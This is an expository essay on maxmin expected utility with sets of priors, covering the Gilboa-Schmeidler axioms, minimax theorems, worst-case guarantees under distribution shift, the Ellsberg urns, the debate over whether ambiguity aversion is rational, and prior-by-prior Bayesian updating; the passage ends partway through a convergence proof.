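# Maxmin expected utility over sets of priors, and what it guarantees when the distribution shifts

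## The rule and the guarantee it gives

Maxmin expected utility, or MEU, is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser cannot settle on one probability distribution. The chooser lists the distributions they have not ruled out, calculates each option's expected utility under every one of them, and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Abraham Wald introduced worst-case planning to statistics in the 1940s. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its present form in 1989, when they worked out which conditions on a person's preferences are equivalent to following it. Engineers, statisticians and machine learning researchers now use the same mathematics under other names, often to protect a decision against a future unlike the data.

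### States, acts and the formula

A *state* is one complete way the relevant part of the world could turn out. An *act* is an option together with the outcome it gives in each state. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, scaled so that a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states that the chooser holds before any data arrive. The *expected utility* of an act f under a prior p, written E_p[u(f)], is the sum over all states of the state's probability under p times the utility of f in that state.

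A Bayesian chooser holds one prior, updates it by Bayes' rule when data come in, and maximizes this sum. MEU puts a set of priors C in place of the single prior and gives each act the value

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)].

A farmer must decide in spring what to do with a field. The season will be wet or dry, and the farmer is willing to say only that the probability of a wet season is between 0.3 and 0.6. The farmer has three options.

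| Act | Utility if wet | Utility if dry | Expected utility at P(wet) = 0.3 | Expected utility at P(wet) = 0.6 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant rice | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Plant millet | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Rent the field out | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The MEU choice is to rent. A Bayesian farmer with a prior of 0.45, the middle of the range, would plant millet, which then has an expected utility of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for each of the other two options.

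The size of C determines how far the rule departs from Bayesian choice. If C has a single member, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If C holds every distribution over the states, it includes those that put all their weight on one state. An average cannot fall below its smallest term, so V(f) is then the utility of f in its worst state. This is Wald's worst-case rule, under which rice scores 0, millet 0.2 and renting 0.45. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, object that a person who follows Wald's rule is extremely pessimistic in every situation, whatever the evidence. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, show why the evidence has no effect. If the data could have occurred in every state, applying Bayes' rule to each member of the set of all distributions gives the same set again. Practical uses of MEU therefore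 have a C between the two extremes, such as all distributions within a stated distance of a reference distribution.

The table checks two priors, although the farmer's range contains infinitely many. Two are enough because expected utility is linear in the prior, a fact that Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, prove for losses. If p is a mixture that puts weight λ on q and 1 − λ on r, then

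E_p[u(f)] = λ E_q[u(f)] + (1 − λ) E_r[u(f)],

and this lies between the values at q and r. A set of priors is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members, and an *extreme point* is a member that is not a mixture of two others. With finitely many states, every member of a closed convex set is a mixture of extreme points, so some extreme point always attains the minimum. This saves a lot of work. Chamberlain (2020), in *Robust Decision Theory and Econometrics*, lets an investor's set consist of all the mixtures of K predictive distributions for asset returns; to score a given portfolio plan, the investor has to compute just K expected utilities.

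It also follows that adding mixtures to a set never changes V. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore work with closed convex sets. They prove that a person's preferences determine exactly one such set, unless the person is indifferent between all acts.

### When a single prior gives the same choice

Renting looks like a choice that no Bayesian would make, because it is not best under any prior. Renting is worth less than 0.5, while rice has expected utility of at least 0.5 when the probability of a wet season is 0.5 or more, and millet has at least 0.5 when it is 0.5 or less. The farmer can also draw lots, planting rice with probability 3/8 and millet with probability 5/8. This lottery is worth 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 0.2 = 0.5 in a wet season and 5/8 × 0.8 = 0.5 in a dry one, which is more than renting gives in either season. No other lottery has a higher V, because none of the farmer's options is worth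 more than 0.5 when P(wet) = 0.5.

The prior 0.5 is the *least favourable prior* in this problem, meaning the member of C under which the highest expected utility from any available act is lowest. It lies inside the range. For a fixed act, some extreme point is always a worst prior, but the least favourable prior need not be an extreme point when the act can change with the prior.

The general result behind the example is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928. It concerns the order of the two steps. A chooser who picks the act after learning p can do no worse than one who must pick first, so

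max over f of min over p of E_p[u(f)] ≤ min over p of max over f of E_p[u(f)].

The theorem gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. In a version by Grünwald and Dawid, there are finitely many states, utilities are bounded, C is closed and convex, the chooser may randomize, and the set of attainable payoff profiles is closed, as it always is with a finite list of basic acts. Then there is an act f* and a prior p* in C such that, for every act f and every p in C,

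E_p*[u(f)] ≤ E_p*[u(f*)] ≤ E_p[u(f*)].

The left inequality makes f* a Bayesian choice for the prior p*. The right one makes p* the worst prior for f*, so V(f*) = E_p*[u(f*)]. Any other act f has V(f) ≤ E_p*[u(f)] ≤ E_p*[u(f*)] = V(f*), so f* is also the MEU choice. Without such conditions the argument can fail, as it did when the farmer could not draw lots. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) adds that in an arbitrary statistical problem the equality may fail, or a least favourable prior may not exist.

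Knowing p* is not always enough to find f*. Under the prior 0.5, rice, millet and every lottery between them tie, yet only the 3-to-5 lottery guarantees 0.5 across the whole range. Grünwald and Dawid give a starker example, in which a player guesses a binary outcome and loses 1 if wrong. The least favourable prior is fifty-fifty, and every way of guessing is optimal against it, but only guessing by a fair coin toss is robust. They remark that the prior is "of no help whatsoever" in finding that answer.

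The least favourable prior is also not a belief. Lim and Park stress that it belongs to one decision problem, changes with the available decision rules, and need not be unique. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* likewise treats worst-case probabilities as a device for reaching a robust decision, worth inspecting but dependent on the utility function and the constraints. For example, if the farmer can choose only between rice and rent, the MEU choice is rent (0.45 against 0.30). A Bayesian would choose rent only if the probability of a wet season were at most 0.45. If sorghum, worth 1 in a dry season and 0 in a wet one, replaces rice, its lowest expected utility is 0.40, so the MEU choice is still rent. A Bayesian would now need a probability of at least 0.55 to choose rent, so no single prior justifies both choices.

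So MEU and Bayesian choice can agree within every single problem and still differ across problems, which makes it important what counts as one problem. Suppose the farmer has two fields, utilities add across them, and the farmer chooses a single plan for both. Planting rice on one field and sorghum on the other yields a total of 1 in either season, while renting out both yields 0.9. The MEU farmer now plants, as a Bayesian with the prior 0.5 would.

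*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) finds the same contrast in financial markets. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang had shown earlier that an investor with several priors, who knows the price, may refuse to trade an asset over a wide interval of prices, which no expected utility maximizer would do. Greinecker and Kuzmics let the investor trade through limit orders, which specify in advance the prices at which to buy or sell. An observer then cannot distinguish the investor from a Bayesian.

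Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that under weak conditions the Bayesian procedures form an essentially complete class, meaning that for any procedure outside the class, some procedure in it does at least as well whatever the truth is. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that someone who takes Wald's approach always chooses as if maximizing expected utility, even when using the worst-case rule. Evidence that distinguishes the worst-case rule from expected utility maximization must therefore come from several choices that the person does not combine into one plan.

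### The guarantee and its proof

The rule comes with a guarantee, whatever its relation to Bayesian choice. Suppose the outcome follows some distribution p that the chooser doesn't know.

*If p belongs to C, the expected utility of f is at least V(f).* This holds because V(f) is the minimum of E_q[u(f)] over all q in C, and p is one of those q. Hansen and Sargent give this lower bound on performance as the reason for minimizing. The MEU choice has the highest such bound. For any other act, some prior in C gives an expected utility no higher than that bound, or arbitrarily close to it where no minimum exists.

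If the true distribution lies just outside the set of priors, the guarantee weakens only slightly. The *total variation distance* between two distributions p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event.

*If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and p is within total variation distance ε of some q in C, the expected utility of f is at least V(f) − ε.* For a quantity between 0 and 1, the expectation equals the area under the curve that gives, for each level t from 0 to 1, the probability that the quantity exceeds t. "The utility of f exceeds t" is an event, so its probabilities under p and q differ by at most ε at every t. The two areas then differ by at most ε as well, and

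E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_q[u(f)] − ε ≥ V(f) − ε.

This bound can't be improved in general, as the rice example shows. Rice has V = 0.30. If the true probability of a wet season is 0.2, which is 0.1 outside the range, the expected utility of rice is 0.20, exactly 0.1 below V. On a utility scale of length L, the loss is at most Lε.

Neither statement depends on the minimax theorem, on convexity or on how the chooser arrived at C. That generality is also a weakness, because the guarantee is only as good as three things it does not supply, namely the set C, the size of V and how much the chooser gives up when the true distribution is favorable. Enlarging C makes the guarantee safer but lowers the floor, and a floor close to the worst possible outcome is useless even though it is true. If the probability of a wet season is really 0.3, the farmer's lottery brings 0.50, while millet would have brought 0.62.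 MEU places no limit on that shortfall. Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest shortfall from the best act for each distribution, often picks a different act.

The guarantee is moreover about an expectation. The farmer who draws lots may draw rice, meet a dry season and end up with nothing.

### Where the set comes from

The answer depends on what MEU is for. Chamberlain separates two purposes: modelling people's observed choices, and making a decision less sensitive to the specification of a model. In the first case, C is part of a description. An economist infers it from a person's choices and tests whether it predicts further choices. The evidence is mixed. In an experiment reported in *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known, although unknown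 probabilities left more room for other models and people varied considerably.

In the second case, a designer chooses C as a safeguard, and no experiment on human preferences can show it to be a mistake. Chamberlain regards expected utility as the correct standard for decisions but still wants protection against a faulty model. Most work on *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) aims to provide this protection. DRO minimizes the worst expected loss over a set of distributions, which is MEU with loss as negative utility, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, name MEU among its theoretical underpinnings. A designer uses MEU mainly for its guarantee, so C must contain the distribution that outcomes will be drawn from, or one close to it.

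Data can help with this when there is an objective frequency. A frequency is *objective* if it belongs to one fixed mechanism that anyone can run repeatedly, such as drawing a ball from an urn, putting it back and shaking. If the draws are independent and the mechanism gives an event probability π, then by the law of large numbers the event's share of the draws converges to π with probability 1, whatever the observer believed at the start. After n draws the standard error of the share is the square root of π(1 − π)/n, about 0.014 for π = 0.3 and n = 1,000. A designer can use such figures to draw a set around the observed frequencies and shrink it as data accumulate. If the set contains the true distribution with probability 95 per cent, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. Kuhn and colleagues survey many such results. In most of them, the data and the outcomes come from the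 same distribution.

The *source* is the distribution that produced the data, and the *target* is the distribution that determines the outcomes. *Distribution shift* means that the two differ. The p in the guarantee is always the target, whereas the law of large numbers applies to the source.

Suppose the farmer has records of 1,000 independent seasons under a stable climate, 300 of them wet, and narrows the range from 0.3–0.6 to 0.27–0.33, about two standard errors either side of the observed share. MEU now recommends millet, as would any Bayesian with a prior in that range. Millet's expected utility is at least 0.60 throughout the new range, but it falls to 0.44 if the climate changes and the probability of a wet season rises to 0.6. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a loss of up to 0.27, the distance from the new set to the target. The wider range, which the farmer gave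 up because of the data, would have contained the target, and the lottery MEU recommended for that range would still have an expected utility of 0.50.

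## Ellsberg's two urns

One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown mix. A bettor names an urn and a colour, and wins a prize if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. Daniel Ellsberg made this problem famous in 1961, forty years after John Maynard Keynes published a version of it. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer the urn with the known mix.

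No single prior fits both preferences. Let the prize have utility 1 and no prize utility 0, so that a bet's expected utility is its probability of winning, and let q be the bettor's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for red means that 0.5 > q, and preferring it for black means that 0.5 > 1 − q. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 > 1, a contradiction. The size of the prize and the bettor's taste for risk make no difference, because every bet has the same two outcomes and anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of winning it.

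An MEU bettor whose set of priors contains every q from 0.4 to 0.6 does have both preferences.

| Bet | Expected utility at q = 0.4 | Expected utility at q = 0.6 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, unknown urn | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Black, unknown urn | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Either colour, known urn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unknown urn, a fair coin picks the colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The urn's description doesn't determine the endpoints 0.4 and 0.6. Any range with 0.5 strictly inside it gives the same pattern, and a bettor whose range covers every mix from all black to all red values a bet on either colour at 0.

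In the last row, mixing raises the lowest expected utility, as it did for the farmer. The coin has a one-half chance of picking the colour of whichever ball is drawn, so the unknown mix no longer matters, and two bets worth 0.4 each combine into one worth 0.5. A Bayesian never gains from mixing, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts and cannot exceed the better one. An MEU bettor who can toss a coin therefore has no reason to avoid the unknown urn, and an observer will see Ellsberg's pattern only if the bettor cannot randomize or doesn't think of it. This calculation treats the coin toss and the draw as one plan. After the coin has landed, the bettor holds a bet on a single colour, worth 0.4, which is a first sign of the reversals that MEU can produce when choices come in sequence.

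### The six axioms

Many rules could reproduce a preference for the known urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out what else a person must accept to be an MEU chooser. In their framework, an act gives a lottery with known odds in each state, and a *constant* act gives the same lottery in every state. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives f's lottery with probability α and g's with probability 1 − α. The notation f ≿ g means that the person finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g means that they find f strictly better, and f ∼ g means that they find the two equally good.

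| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Change from standard theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weak order | The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive. | f ≿ g or g ≿ f; if f ≿ g and g ≿ h, then f ≿ h | None |
| 2. Certainty-independence | Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, preserves their order. | For constant h and 0 < α < 1: αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h exactly when f ≻ g | Weaker: standard theory lets h be any act |
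| 3. Continuity | If g lies strictly between f and h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some mixture is worse. | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some α, β between 0 and 1 | None |
| 4. Monotonicity | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. | If f(s) ≿ g(s) for every state s, then f ≿ g | None |
| 5. Uncertainty aversion | A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either of them. | If f ∼ g and 0 < α < 1, then αf + (1 − α)g ≿ f | New: standard theory implies that the mixture is exactly as good |
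| 6. Non-degeneracy | The person is not indifferent between all acts. | f ≻ g for some f and g | None |

The urn shows why the bettor must give up the standard independence axiom, which applies to mixtures with any act. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) uses an example of this kind. Let f be the bet on red and g the bet on black, both from the unknown urn, and suppose the bettor finds them equally good. Suppose each is then mixed half and half with f. Mixing f with itself changes nothing, while mixing g with f gives the coin toss, which removes the uncertainty about the urn. A bettor who values this protection will prefer the second mixture and so violate independence.

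A constant act gives no such protection, because it yields the same utility in every state. If the bettor mixes a bet on each colour half and half with a sure utility of 0.5, both mixtures are worth 0.45 and the tie remains. Certainty-independence keeps the independence axiom only for mixtures with constant acts, which provide no hedge.

### From the axioms to a set of priors

According to the theorem, a person satisfies the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u on lotteries and a nonempty closed convex set of priors C such that

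f ≿ g if and only if V(f) ≥ V(g),

where V is again the lowest expected utility over C.

One direction is easy to check. Adding a constant to an act's utility in every state adds the same constant to every expected utility, including the lowest. This is most of what certainty-independence requires. Uncertainty aversion follows because the lowest expected utility of an average of two acts is at least the average of their lowest expected utilities.

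The other direction starts from preferences alone and must construct both u and C. Constant acts are lotteries, and among them certainty-independence is the ordinary independence axiom, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern expected utility theorem gives u.

Monotonicity and continuity imply that every other act is exactly as good as some lottery, and we take that lottery's utility as the act's value. Monotonicity also implies that the value depends only on the act's *utility profile*, the list of utilities it gives in the various states. We write I(a) for the value of profile a. Mixing acts with constant acts shows that I(λa) = λI(a) for every λ ≥ 0 and that I(a + c) = I(a) + c for every constant c.

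Uncertainty aversion then makes I *superadditive*, meaning that I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). Because of the scaling property, it is enough to prove the inequality for averages:

I(½a + ½b) ≥ ½I(a) + ½I(b).

If a and b have the same value, this is uncertainty aversion itself. If I(a) is larger than I(b) by an amount d, raise b by d in every state. The raised profile has the same value as a, so uncertainty aversion applies and gives

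I(½a + ½b + ½d) ≥ ½I(a) + ½I(b) + ½d.

The left side equals I(½a + ½b) + ½d, and ½d cancels. A function with both the scaling property and superadditivity is called *superlinear*. An ordinary expectation always gives equality here, whereas the axioms allow for ambiguity by letting the inequality be strict.

The last step finds the priors. For any profile b, the profiles with a higher value than b form a convex set, by superlinearity. This set excludes b, the constant profile with the same value as b, and every mixture of the two. A *separating hyperplane*, the higher-dimensional version of a straight line between two convex regions, therefore runs between this set and those profiles. Its coefficients are weights on the states. Monotonicity makes them nonnegative, and after rescaling they add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution p. Because the hyperplane touches both b and the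 constant profile of equal value, E_p[b] = I(b), and E_p[a] ≥ I(a) for every other profile a. Repeating the construction for every b gives a collection of priors, and C is the smallest closed convex set that contains them. Every prior in C gives each profile a an expected value of at least I(a), and some prior gives exactly I(a), so I(a) is the minimum expected value over C.

With two states, one can draw the construction on paper. Let x be the utility if the ball is red and y the utility if it is black. For the bettor in the table, the profiles at least as good as a bet on red satisfy

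0.4x + 0.6y ≥ 0.4 and 0.6x + 0.4y ≥ 0.4.

The bet on red is the point (1, 0), where the boundary of the region is the line 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4. The coefficients are the probabilities of red and black under the prior with q = 0.4. At (0, 1), the bet on black, the coefficients come from the prior with q = 0.6. The two lines meet in a kink at the sure outcome (0.4, 0.4), where a line with any q between 0.4 and 0.6 can touch the region without entering it. A Bayesian's boundary would be a single straight line.

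C is unique exactly when the sixth axiom holds. Suppose two different closed convex sets represented the same preferences. One would contain a prior p that the other lacks. Separating p from the other set yields an act f whose expected utility under p is below its minimum over that set, so the two sets assign f different values. A lottery with a utility strictly between those values would be better than f under one set and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption that both represent the same preferences. If the sixth axiom fails, the person is indifferent between all acts, so u is constant and every set represents the preferences.

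### Belief or information

C is unique only among sets used in the maxmin formula. A different formula can describe the same choices with a different set, so the theorem does not show that C lists the probabilities the person considers possible. Suppose a second bettor considers every q from 0 to 1 and scores each act by 0.6 times its lowest expected utility plus 0.4 times its highest. Red from the unknown urn then scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and so does black. The coin toss scores 0.5. This bettor gives every act that depends on the unknown urn the same score as the MEU bettor with the range 0.4 to 0.6, so the two rank such acts identically. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, cites a result by Marciano Siniscalchi that this kind of replication is possible in many cases.

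The difficulty arises because the 1989 model contains choices but no information. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, add it. Their decision maker learns that the true distribution lies in a given set P and ranks pairs of an information set and an act. The same bet can therefore be better in one informational situation than in another, as when a bettor compares black from the known urn with black from the unknown one. Their axioms lead to MEU, but the minimum runs over a selected set φ(P), which may be smaller than P. One person is more averse to imprecision than another exactly when their selected sets are larger, whatever the two people's attitudes to risk. With further axioms, the selected set takes the form

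φ(P) = (1 − ε){s(P)} + εP,

where s(P) is the *Steiner point* of P, a kind of geometric centre, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. If ε = 0, the person maximizes expected utility under the central distribution. If ε = 1, they take the minimum over everything they have been told is possible.

For the unknown urn, P contains every q from 0 to 1, and its centre is 0.5. With ε = 0.2, the selected set runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The bettor in the table may therefore have been told that the mix lies in this range, or may know nothing about the mix and be mildly averse to imprecision.

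These two bettors make the same choices, but only the one with the information has a floor of 0.4. For the other, the bet on red may be worth 0, because the unknown urn may contain no red balls. A bettor's attitude has no effect on whether the set contains the true distribution, so a designer who wants the guarantee needs the informational reading, or at least ε = 1.

Gilboa and colleagues also connect evidence and choice, by describing a person with two rankings. One contains only *objectively rational* preferences, which the person can convince others are right. It is incomplete because evidence often doesn't settle which option is better. The other contains *subjectively rational* preferences, which others cannot convince the person are wrong. It is complete because the person has to choose. Under their axioms, f is objectively at least as good as g when every prior in C gives it at least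 as high an expected utility, a unanimity rule that goes back to the economist Truman Bewley.

Two conditions link the rankings. Under *consistency*, the person follows every objective preference. Under *caution*, the person chooses a constant act over an uncertain one unless the uncertain act is objectively at least as good. Together they lead to MEU with the same set C, so uncertainty aversion no longer has to be assumed.

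Suppose a bettor can either bet on red from the unknown urn or take a sure utility of 0.39. The bet has the higher expected utility for every q from 0.4 to 0.6, so the bettor takes it. If the sure utility is 0.41, the bet is better under some priors and worse under others, and a cautious bettor takes the sure utility. The bettor switches at 0.40, the bet's lowest expected utility over that range.

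The result depends mainly on caution, which Gilboa and colleagues call a much more demanding assumption than consistency. Without caution, but with the other axioms of MEU in place, the person may take the minimum over a smaller set than the one behind the unanimity rule. They also concede that what counts as hard evidence is partly subjective, like the choice of a significance level in a statistical test. That seems right to me as a description of practice, and it means "objective" here refers to what others will accept, a weaker standard than truth.

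Nehring treats the set of priors as representing a person's beliefs. Hunches and common sense usually narrow the possibilities much further than the data alone, so beliefs and information coincide only in special cases. Nehring also objects to shrinking a set towards its centre, because the result depends on how someone describes the problem. Suppose the unknown urn may contain balls of five colours, including black, in any proportions. The centre gives each colour a probability of 0.2, and with ε = 0.2 a bet on black is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the bettor describes the same draw as "black or not black", the centre gives black a probability of 0.5 and the same bet is worth 0.40.

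Several rival models also produce the Ellsberg choices. *Alpha-maxmin* preferences average the lowest and highest expected utility over a set, as the second bettor did with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In the *smooth* model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, the person assigns a probability μ(p) to each candidate distribution p and maximizes the sum of μ(p)φ(E_p[u(f)]), where a concave function φ lowers the value of acts whose expected utility varies between candidates. If q = 0.4 and q = 0.6 are equally probable and φ(x) = −1/x, a bet on either colour from the unknown urn is as good as a sure 0.48. The *variational* preferences of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini replace the set with a penalty c(p) and give an act the value V(f) = min over all p of (E_p[u(f)] + c(p)). MEU is the case where the penalty is zero inside C and infinite outside it. Because V(f) is a minimum, the act's expected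 utility is at least V(f) − c(p) under every p. The smooth model's value of 0.48 is not a lower bound, since the bet's expected utility is only 0.4 if q = 0.4. The smooth model has the advantage that Bayes' rule updates μ directly. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) combines the two approaches by constructing a worst-case set from a probability over distributions and a separate measure of ambiguity aversion. Under its continuity conditions, the set contracts as data concentrate that probability on one distribution.

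### The charge of irrationality

A model can describe the Ellsberg choices without showing that they are sensible. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the choices are mistakes in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), and published the argument again as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler's later work, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone has explained the analysis. The Ellsberg choices may seem to pass this test when considered alone, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein confront the bettor with what the choices imply over time.

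Their main example uses an urn with 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. For a prize of 10, the typical bettor prefers a bet on black to a bet on red, but prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". An MEU bettor who allows every mix has these preferences, since the four bets are worth 10/3, 0, 20/3 and 10/3, in that order. These preferences violate the *sure-thing principle* of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which states where two acts give the same outcome should not affect their ranking. Yellow loses in both single-colour bets and wins in both of the others, so a bettor who prefers black to red should also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

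In a variant, the bettor first decides whether to pay a cost S to raise the payoff on yellow from 0 to 10. The bettor then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red. The best advance plan is to bet on black without paying and on red after paying. But once the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow, the remaining choice is the same whether or not the bettor paid, so following the plan means letting a sunk cost determine the bet. A bettor who instead applies Bayes' rule to each prior after learning this will bet on black in both cases, and so abandon the plan to bet on red after paying.

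The example is a little unfair in one respect, because the payoff on yellow changes the plan, not the money spent. With that payoff in place, someone who bets on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which has a known probability of 2/3. Viewed before any news arrives, the bet is an ordinary hedge. The objection still has force after the news, because the bettor then gives weight to a payoff that can no longer occur.

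Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that no method of updating sets of priors can ensure that beliefs change only in response to facts, as economists expect, without making the person reverse plans. They offer a simpler explanation of the experiments. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may have arranged the odds, so wariness of unknown odds is a good habit, and people carry it over to laboratories where nobody can manipulate the urn.

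On LessWrong, So8res defends a single prior, makes a similar point about suspicion, and adds risk aversion and loss aversion as sources of apparent ambiguity aversion. But suspicion can explain the two-urn choices only if the bettor thinks the mix may depend on the bet. If someone fills the urn before the bettor freely names a colour, at least one colour has an even chance or better under any single prior, so a suspicious Bayesian would not prefer the known urn for both colours.

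So8res also describes a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, and the other wins 60 cents on tails and loses 50 on heads. Each bet has an expected gain of 5 cents at even odds, but an expected loss of 6 cents at the worst probability in the range, so an MEU chooser refuses either bet offered alone. The MEU chooser accepts the two together, because the pair gains 10 cents for certain. A Bayesian with any prior in the range would take at least one of the bets if they were offered separately. So8res grants that a rational agent could have such preferences, but concludes that ambiguity aversion in humans is a bias.

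As with the farmer's two fields, the result depends on whether the two offers are treated as one problem or as two. A person who knows both offers are coming will plan to accept both.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's article drew several replies, and Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009) count the exchange among the field's "hot debates" in *Decision theory under uncertainty*. Some defenders answered that Ellsberg's examples are too narrow a basis for judging ambiguity-sensitive preferences. Gilboa and colleagues' work suggests another answer, because their notion of subjective rationality rests on much the same test of embarrassment. A bettor who breaks the independence axiom can point to the hedge and need not feel embarrassed. Gilboa and colleagues regard the force of each axiom as an empirical question about which arguments convince people, and the same holds for the sunk-cost example.

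Nehring accepts part of the criticism but concludes that, if ambiguity aversion is rational, the difficulties over time may be real ones that people have to live with. Nehring's deeper objection is that the usual models treat ambiguity aversion as a taste, and so do not explain why a lack of evidence should call for it. Nehring thinks the rational aim is robustness, meaning that a choice should not rest on an arbitrary selection among reasonable priors.

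A version of Pascal's wager with more than twenty rival gods illustrates the idea. A secular life is worth −10 if one of the gods exists and 0 if none does. Following a faith is worth 9 if its own god exists, −11 if another god does, and −1 if there is none. The evidence favours no faith over the others, so any choice among them is arbitrary, and a person might as well draw lots. With m faiths, the lottery is worth −11 + 20/m if a god exists, which is less than −10 when m is above 20. The lottery also does worse than a secular life if no god exists. Nehring concludes that the person should choose the secular life. The argument no longer holds if the state permits only one faith, because whether a choice is robust in this sense depends on which other acts are available.

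Nehring's own rule therefore treats the urns differently from MEU. When reasonable priors disagree about two options, it prescribes an even chance of each. Suppose a bettor can bet on red from either urn, and the unknown urn's probability of red, q, is between 0.4 and 0.6. Under Nehring's rule, the bettor should toss a coin to choose the urn. This gives an expected utility of 0.45 if q = 0.4 and 0.55 if q = 0.6, while the known urn gives 0.5 in both cases. Nehring's choice is more even-handed between the priors, but its worst-case expected utility is lower. Engineers usually call a decision robust when its worst case is good, which is what MEU provides.

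None of this settles which probabilities belong in the set, and Bayesians face the same problem with their single prior. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that Bayesian methodology does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Someone who bets only once on the unknown urn has to rely on judgment unless they can first draw from it many times and count the colours.

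## Repeated draws from one urn

Suppose the bettor can draw from the unknown urn before betting, each time noting the colour, putting the ball back and shaking the urn. After enough draws, a Bayesian will predict the next colour about as well as someone who has counted the balls. An MEU bettor usually will too, because the predictions of the different priors converge as the draws accumulate, and once they agree, taking the minimum over the priors makes no difference.

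Repeated draws involve two levels of probability. A *model* gives the probability of each colour on a single draw, so it corresponds to one possible mix of balls. In this section, a *prior* is the bettor's probability distribution over models before the first draw. The prior's prediction for the next draw is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by the probability it gives each model.

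### Updating every prior

Under *prior-by-prior updating*, the bettor applies Bayes' rule separately to every prior in the set. If L(θ) is the probability that model θ gives to the draws seen so far, a prior μ becomes

μ(θ | draws) = μ(θ)L(θ) / Σ_t μ(t)L(t),

where the sum runs over all models t. The bettor then values a bet by its lowest expected utility over the updated set.

Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, use an urn with three balls, each white or red. Exactly two have the same colour, so the frequency of white is 1/3 or 2/3. The bettor has two priors, one that gives each frequency a weight of 1/2 and another that gives 1/4 to the frequency 1/3 and 3/4 to the frequency 2/3. A white draw is twice as probable under 2/3 as under 1/3, so it doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and a red draw halves them.

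| Draws so far | Chance of white, first prior | Chance of white, second prior | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| 1 red | 0.444 | 0.533 | 0.089 |
| 6 white, 3 red | 0.630 | 0.653 | 0.024 |
| 20 white, 10 red | 0.6663 | 0.6666 | 0.0002 |

In the third row, white leads by three draws, so the odds have doubled three times, from 1:1 to 8:1 under the first prior and from 3:1 to 24:1 under the second. The posterior weights on 2/3 are then 8/9 and 24/25, which give the two predictions. The gap can also widen for a while, as the second row shows. If the true frequency is 2/3, white's lead grows by one every three draws on average, and in the long run the gap halves about every three draws.

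Adding mixtures of the two priors to the set still changes nothing after updating, because the posterior of a mixture is a mixture of the two posteriors.

Marinacci and Massari measure an act's ambiguity by the difference between its highest and lowest expected utility over the set of priors. *Ambiguity fades* on a sequence of draws if the largest total variation distance between any two priors' predictions goes to zero. The ambiguity of every bet on the next draw then also goes to zero, because this distance limits how much the bet's expected utility can differ from one prior to another.

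The definition covers only bets on the next draw. Prior-by-prior updating can still reverse a plan for a series of choices, as in the sunk-cost example.

### Why the priors come to agree

Massimo Marinacci proved in 2002 that ambiguity fades when someone samples repeatedly with replacement from a single urn and every prior gives positive weight to the true mix. With probability 1, all the posteriors concentrate on that mix. If there are finitely many possible mixes, the proof takes only a few lines.

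Let θ* be the true model, and suppose that every prior gives it a weight of at least δ > 0. For every prior in the set, Bayes' rule implies that

posterior weight on all other models ≤ (1/δ) × max over θ ≠ θ* of L(θ)/L(θ*).

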